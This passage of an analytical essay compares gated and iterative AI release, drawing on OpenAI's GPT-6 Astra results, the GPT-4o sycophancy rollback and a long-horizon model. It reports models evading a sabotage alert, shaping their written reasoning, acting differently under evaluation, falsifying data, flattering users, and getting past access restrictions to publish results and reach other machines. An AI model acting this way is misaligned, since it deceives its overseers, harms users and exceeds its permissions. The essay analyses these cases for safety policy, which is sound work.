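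OpenAI's case is weaker where it uses good alignment results to compensate for worse monitoring. Astra's written reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than Sol's, and Astra has more control over what it writes there. When OpenAI told the models to write their reasoning in a particular way, for example by avoiding certain words, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases of moderate length and Sol in 16.1%. When OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out sabotage secretly, Astra sometimes avoided the alert that would page the security team. A specialised monitor that could see the full record, including the model's actions, caught nearly all the sabotage.

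OpenAI concluded that better alignment made it confident enough to release the model anyway. But AISI's and Apollo's findings are reasons to trust the alignment results less. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for Sol. However, across Apollo's tests, Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned, so the lower rate may not reflect how it behaves outside tests. OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate alignment. It didn't say what the limit was, so outsiders cannot tell how close Astra came to it.

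##### Later evidence about its abilities

On 1 December AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models received only the goal of taking control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. Sol never succeeded. Eleven successes in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as about 76% (0.05^(1/11)), which would still be high for such a task.

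This result came almost three months after Astra's release and supports OpenAI's earlier classification of the model. One of OpenAI's two conditions for the Critical level is that a model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

The test is weaker evidence of what an attacker could do with Astra. AISI had disabled the safeguards, no security staff were defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the released model had stricter safeguards.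 That is a fair answer about ordinary customers, but it makes the safety of the release depend on those safeguards.

#### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In September 2026, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the company had shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to concern that existing protections may not be enough for future models.

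OpenAI had therefore released one model despite evidence that it sometimes exceeded its scope, and within a month withheld its successor for the same kind of fault. These decisions may still be consistent. GPT-6.1 may have strayed more often or more seriously, and OpenAI may have trusted its own tests more than AISI's simulation. OpenAI may also have become less willing to accept the risk after another incident between the two decisions, on 20 September, when a model in training reached the internet.

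To tell these explanations apart, outsiders would need both models' failure rates on the same tests and the rate OpenAI was prepared to accept. Withholding a model can make such evidence harder to get, because developers usually publish system cards for models they release. But Anthropic published more than 240 pages on Mythos Preview without putting the model on general sale.

For customers, the decision was more like a delay than a cancellation, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about seven weeks after reports that it had shelved GPT-6.1.

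## Gated and iterative development compared

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal tests, but a few months earlier it had discovered faults in another model only by letting its staff use it. These cases reflect different approaches to making a model safe. Gated development delays each step until there is evidence to support it. Iterative development takes a limited step, observes the results and corrects the model before going further. Both approaches come from engineering, where each soon borrowed from the other.

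### Cooper's gates and Boehm's spiral

Robert Cooper, who studied product development at McMaster University in Canada, introduced the term "Stage-Gate" in 1988. His *The Stage-Gate Model* describes five stages from concept to launch, with a gate before each. At each gate, the project team presents results that managers specified in advance, and senior managers judge them against set criteria. They can approve the project, kill it, put it on hold or send it back for more work. These "gatekeepers" control the money and staff for the next stage, so a project cannot simply continue without their approval.

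Cooper's gates mainly protect a company from wasting money on a bad product, while a safety gate also protects other people. This difference affects how much work can sensibly start before a decision. *Winning at new products* (Cooper, 2006) allows a team to train the sales force or order raw materials before the launch gate. The team weighs the cost of delay against the money it would waste if managers cancelled the project. If the early work costs $100,000 and the chance of cancellation is 20%, the expected waste is $20,000, so starting early makes sense if it saves more than that. The rule works because the company bears both costs. It would be a poor guide to giving people early access to a dangerous model, because the company would save time while others bore much of the harm.

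Barry Boehm, a software engineer at the American defence contractor TRW, proposed the spiral model in the same year. Programmers had once written code first and fixed it later, until the fixes made it too tangled to change. The "waterfall" model was meant to prevent this by requiring them to complete and fully document each stage before starting the next. In *A Spiral Model of Software Development and Enhancement*, Boehm (1988) objected that the waterfall model led projects to write elaborate specifications of things they poorly understood, and then a lot of unusable code. In his model, developers work in cycles. In each cycle, they set objectives, identify the largest risks, reduce them with prototypes or other methods, and hold a review at which everyone concerned commits to the next cycle.

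*Spiral Development* (Boehm, 2000) describes a case from the early 1980s in which TRW agreed to build a government information system that would respond in under one second, partly because surveys suggested that users needed this. The 2,000 pages of specifications kept this requirement, and the design would have cost nearly $100 million. TRW then built a prototype, watched people use it, and found that a four-second response satisfied users 90% of the time, which cut the cost to $30 million.

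Boehm's original spiral model had no fixed checkpoints, but he later added three milestones. One has pass/fail criteria that let customers and other stakeholders hold up the project. Cooper built rapid cycles of building, testing and revising into his stages, and calls the process "anything but linear". Both compare their method to stud poker, in which players see more cards before they place larger bets. The comparison suits investment better than safety, because players who fold lose only what they have already bet.

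### From GPT-2 to iterative deployment

OpenAI tried something similar with GPT-2 in 2019, releasing it in four sizes over nine months, from 124 million parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) to 1.5 billion. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the release, explains that the intervals gave the company time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped to use the time to test for bias and prepare for misuse, and to let society adapt.

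Releasing each size gave OpenAI evidence for deciding whether to release the next. After releasing the 774-million-parameter version, it planned to release the largest one within a few months, but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the smaller model could change that plan.

In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of text from the largest GPT-2 model at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the next smaller one. Because the last increase was small, OpenAI became more inclined to release the largest model. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda, and OpenAI's own detector recognised only about 95% of the largest model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and published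 the weights in November.

That absence of evidence was not very informative, because anyone could run the downloaded models where OpenAI couldn't see them. The company admitted that it could not be aware of all threats. Staged release allowed OpenAI to withhold the next larger model, but not to withdraw one that people had already downloaded.

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, replied that the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that someone had to create them. Once others had released larger models, holding back GPT-2 could prevent much less misuse, but OpenAI kept to its schedule because it wanted to provide a complete test case.

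OpenAI later said it had been cautious with GPT-2 because it expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level ability, to arrive in a sudden jump. It thought the only way to prepare was to treat weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems instead, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. This view is the basis of iterative deployment, and OpenAI concludes that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

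The conclusion depends on how well lessons carry over from one model to the next. OpenAI itself calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive". If a new model is much more capable than the last, developers may have learned little from the last one about the dangers that matter most. The company also acknowledges that some risks may be too great to accept despite the benefits. In that case, it might restrict a model to trusted users, or release tools the model has developed instead of the model itself.

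### The argument for iterating

The argument for iterative deployment has four premises:

- Tests cannot foresee everything that will happen when people use a model.
- A limited release reveals failures that the tests missed.
- Those failures are small enough to bear.
- The developer can undo the release.

If all four are true, a careful release teaches the developer more than further testing would, at an acceptable cost.

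Testing before release misses some faults because it covers too few conversations. If a fault appears in one conversation in 100,000, a test of 10,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of finding it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Releasing a model to 1% of them would produce about 50 cases in a week, even if each person had only one conversation. But finding a fault this way doesn't show that the developer had tested enough before release. People inside the company had already discussed some of the failures that are later found in use, and a developer that treats release as a test has less reason to look for such failures beforehand.

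A limited release also reveals a failure only if someone notices it and the developer hears about it. Users complain about wrong answers, but they may enjoy flattery, and criminals don't report that a model has helped them. Early users may also differ from later ones. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, which would widen the range of uses covered and give outside auditors less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results. A developer that widens access after a few days will also miss faults that take longer to appear. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) finds no standard interval between stages, but notes that substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes weeks, months or years.

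Even a clean record leaves a lot of uncertainty about rare events. If a million uses produce no serious incident, the true rate could still be about three in a million, because a rate that high would produce no incidents about 5% of the time. Over a billion uses, that rate would mean about 3,000 incidents.

Whether the failures are tolerable depends on the kind of harm. An awkward answer is easy to tolerate, although a minor fault can do a lot of damage in total when hundreds of millions of people encounter it. Iteration is harder to justify when the harm is severe and irreversible, because the developer learns only after something has gone wrong. If a model helps someone kill thousands of people, correcting it afterwards can't undo the harm. OpenAI accepts this distinction and relies on extensive testing before launch for the severe risks it knows about, while looking to real use for subtler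 problems such as changes in tone. This is sensible, but it requires the company to know in advance which dangers are severe. If a model has a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test, a company that relies on learning from use will discover it only after it has caused serious harm.

A developer clearly cannot undo a release after publishing the weights, but it can also lose that ability unexpectedly if the weights leak. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service, intending to release the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. The leak mainly brought forward a release that Stability AI had already planned. For a model too dangerous to publish, a similar leak would make a reversible release permanent, so iterative deployment of such a model depends on keeping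 the weights secure.

### The argument for gating

Gating also depends on assumptions that can be false: that the gate's criterion tracks the danger, that the test is valid, and that the harm avoided by waiting outweighs the drawbacks of waiting.

TRW's one-second requirement was precise and agreed in advance, but it was too strict. A safety criterion can also omit a danger altogether, as Anthropic's thresholds did with Claude Mythos Preview's skill in computer security. Developers can describe some dangers, such as help with making a biological weapon, fairly well before they see a model. They often learn how to describe others, such as flattery or reckless persistence, only after a model has displayed them. Gates therefore suit the first kind better. They are also hard to replace when a developer plans to publish the weights, because even an imperfect criterion is then better than none.

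A test can be invalid because it is too short, as well as because of weak elicitation or evaluation awareness. If a model has a 0.1% chance of taking a harmful action in each hour of work, it will pass 99.9% of one-hour tests. Over a hundred-hour task, the chance of at least one harmful action is about 9.5% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), even if the hourly risk stays constant. A developer that tests only short tasks could therefore wrongly pass the model with great confidence.

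A defender of gates can reply that the evidence doesn't have to come from tests. A developer could hold the public release until staff have used the model under monitoring for a month without a serious incident. This gate would use the kind of evidence that iteration provides.

#### How long it is worth waiting

Boehm measures risk exposure as the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. The longer a company tests, the less it expects to lose from defects and the more it expects to lose from reaching the market late. The best time to ship is when the total expected loss is lowest, which is much earlier for an internet start-up than for a nuclear power plant.

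Suppose that undetected faults would cost $100 million on average if a company released its product today, that each week of testing halves this figure, and that each day of delay costs $1 million. The combined cost of faults and delay is lowest after about 23 days of testing, when another day would save roughly what it costs. If the faults would cost $1 billion, the best time to release is after about 46 days. A company that counts only its own losses might use the $100 million figure even when $1 billion is closer to the total harm, and so release the product about 23 days too early.

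Delay can also harm the public. Defenders of computer systems may be waiting for a tool that would help them. Holding back a model also prevents little misuse if others release an equivalent one, as happened with GPT-2. Irreversible harm is a strong reason to wait, but alone it could justify waiting forever. In the example, a tenfold increase in the potential harm adds only 23 days to the wait, because testing keeps reducing the risk. Once further tests stop finding faults, waiting no longer helps, and the developer has to add safeguards, accept the remaining risk or cancel the release.

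### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model in ChatGPT in May 2024 and then updated it several times. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that the company released and withdrew within days.

OpenAI tests many small changes to a model's training separately, then combines the promising ones. This update included changes meant to make better use of memory, fresher data and user feedback. One added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

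Before launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard test questions and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and was researching related problems, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy.

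The main warning came from expert testers who talked to the model. Some said it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, although the testing did not explicitly identify sycophancy. The update had otherwise done well, and OpenAI released it despite these concerns because users in the A/B test liked the model. OpenAI later called this decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating OpenAI had just used to train the model. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would do well in both the training and the test. The expert testers' impressions were vague, but they were more independent of the training.

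OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The correction was quick, but many people had already used the model for several days, some for deeply personal advice that OpenAI couldn't withdraw.

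The company announced several changes to its launch process:

- Problems with behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, can block a launch, even if the evidence is only a proxy measure or testers' judgement.
- Sycophancy tests become part of the deployment process.
- Hands-on testing carries more weight in the final decision.
- Some models go through an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try them and give feedback before launch.
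- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

OpenAI also promised to improve its standard evaluations and A/B tests. Its commitment to block a launch based on testers' judgement is the most important change, because it addresses the decision that went wrong, and it is also the hardest for outsiders to check. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour in 2026, but that model exceeded its authority, which is more obviously dangerous than flattering people.

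### The long-horizon model of 2026

The other case concerns a model that OpenAI built to work alone for very long periods. In spring 2026, the company announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim in geometry. In July, it described what happened when a limited number of staff used the model under monitoring.

Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one task, it worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post the results only on the company's internal messaging service, but it followed the contest's instructions to publish them, getting past a restriction on outside access. In another task, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was meant to solve.

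OpenAI's existing evaluations had not revealed this behaviour, partly because many of its controls checked one action at a time. Over hours or days, a model can take a series of steps that each look acceptable but lead to a result nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused staff access and used the failures to build new evaluations designed to provoke similar behaviour. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained the new model to remember them better. It built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

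To test the monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions. The company judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity, though an outside reviewer might have judged some more harshly. The missed actions included attempts to connect to other employees' machines without a good reason, and a command that would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop on one machine, though it timed out.

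A replay is a reasonable first check, but it covers only situations the developer already knows about. The model also acts partly at random, and OpenAI could not reconstruct the settings perfectly, so a replayed session might not have reached the original problem. The company restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards over the next several weeks. That was encouraging evidence about restricted use by staff over a short period. OpenAI was also adjusting the monitor to interrupt users less often, so the safeguards were still changing.

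OpenAI quickly withdrew the published contest entry, but other participants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries. One of these came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which credited the source during a test by another company. This caused no harm because the result was a better way to train a small model. Withdrawal would have been just as ineffective if the model had published stolen data or a working cyberattack.

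### Why both sides can claim these cases

A supporter of iteration can point out that both faults came to light in use after tests had missed them. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, and it caught the long-horizon model's behaviour before any customer had access. In both cases, OpenAI then had better tests than it could have designed beforehand. OpenAI makes this argument about the long-horizon model, and says that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour.

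A supporter of gates can reply that OpenAI had a warning about GPT-4o before launch but lacked a rule that gave that warning enough weight. The A/B test, a limited release meant to reveal faults, instead gave the company a reason to go ahead. With the long-horizon model, limiting access to a few monitored users kept the failures small, and OpenAI restored access only after it had new evidence. In both cases, OpenAI responded by setting stricter conditions for the next step, among other changes.

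The disagreement is partly about whether testing could have caught these problems before the models were used. Testing for sycophancy might have caught the GPT-4o problem with little extra work, since OpenAI already knew about the risk. The long-horizon model's persistence was harder to anticipate, so the argument for learning from use is stronger there. OpenAI could learn from both failures only because they were bearable, so neither is much evidence about severe harm. OpenAI's three-stage review, introduced later in 2026, combines the approaches by using evidence from one level of access to decide on the next.

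### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators have another way to combine a gate with repeated changes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them. Devices that use AI may need frequent adjustment, and a separate application for each change would be slow, so the FDA lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device.

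The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. According to Mondaq, this applies only to changes specified in the plan and made in the way the plan describes. The manufacturer can thus obtain approval for a device and its future versions together, according to the National Law Review.

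For example, the manufacturer of a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might plan to retrain it every six months on images from new scanners. The plan could require each version to find at least 95% of the strokes in a set of scans kept out of training, without raising more false alarms than the previous version. The manufacturer could introduce any version that passed, and would otherwise keep the old one in use. A change that made the program look for tumours would fall outside the plan. The gate is the FDA's approval of the plan's limits, after which the manufacturer can iterate within them.

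A similar plan could work for some changes to an AI model. A developer might specify in advance how it will update a classifier that blocks dangerous requests, which attacks the new version must withstand, and how many harmless requests it may block. Compliance with such a plan would be easier to check than a judgement after each update about whether the change was important enough to need new tests.

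The comparison fails for most changes to the model itself. The stroke program has one job, and doctors can establish whether a patient had a stroke. A general-purpose model has no such limit on its uses, and for qualities like sycophancy there is often no agreed right answer to test against. Developers also can't specify what a training run will change. OpenAI could have described every planned improvement in the GPT-4o update and still missed the effect of combining them. A run meant to improve coding might also make a model better at attacking computer systems.

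There is also a difference in who approves the plan. The FDA can refuse a manufacturer's plan, whereas AI developers mostly approve their own.

The table compares how the three practices handle safety work while a system is still changing.

| | Gated development | Iterative development | Change control plan for a medical device |
|---|---|---|---|
| When tests run | During development, with a decision before each controlled step | Before a limited release, then throughout use | Before the first approval, then before each planned change |
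| Version tested | Ideally the release candidate; otherwise an earlier checkpoint with a safety buffer | The version in use, and each update to it | The original device, then each modified version |
| What a bad result does | Holds the step until the developer fixes the problem or cancels | Leads to a correction, narrower access or a return to the previous version | Keeps the modified version out of use |
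| Who can stop work | Whoever has authority over the gate, usually the company's leaders | Staff who run the service, and sometimes automated monitors | The FDA can refuse the plan; the manufacturer must hold back a version that fails |
| What happens after release | Monitoring is optional unless the policy requires it; the next major step needs a new decision | Monitoring is essential, and its findings guide the next version and any wider access | The manufacturer can make approved changes; others may need a new application |
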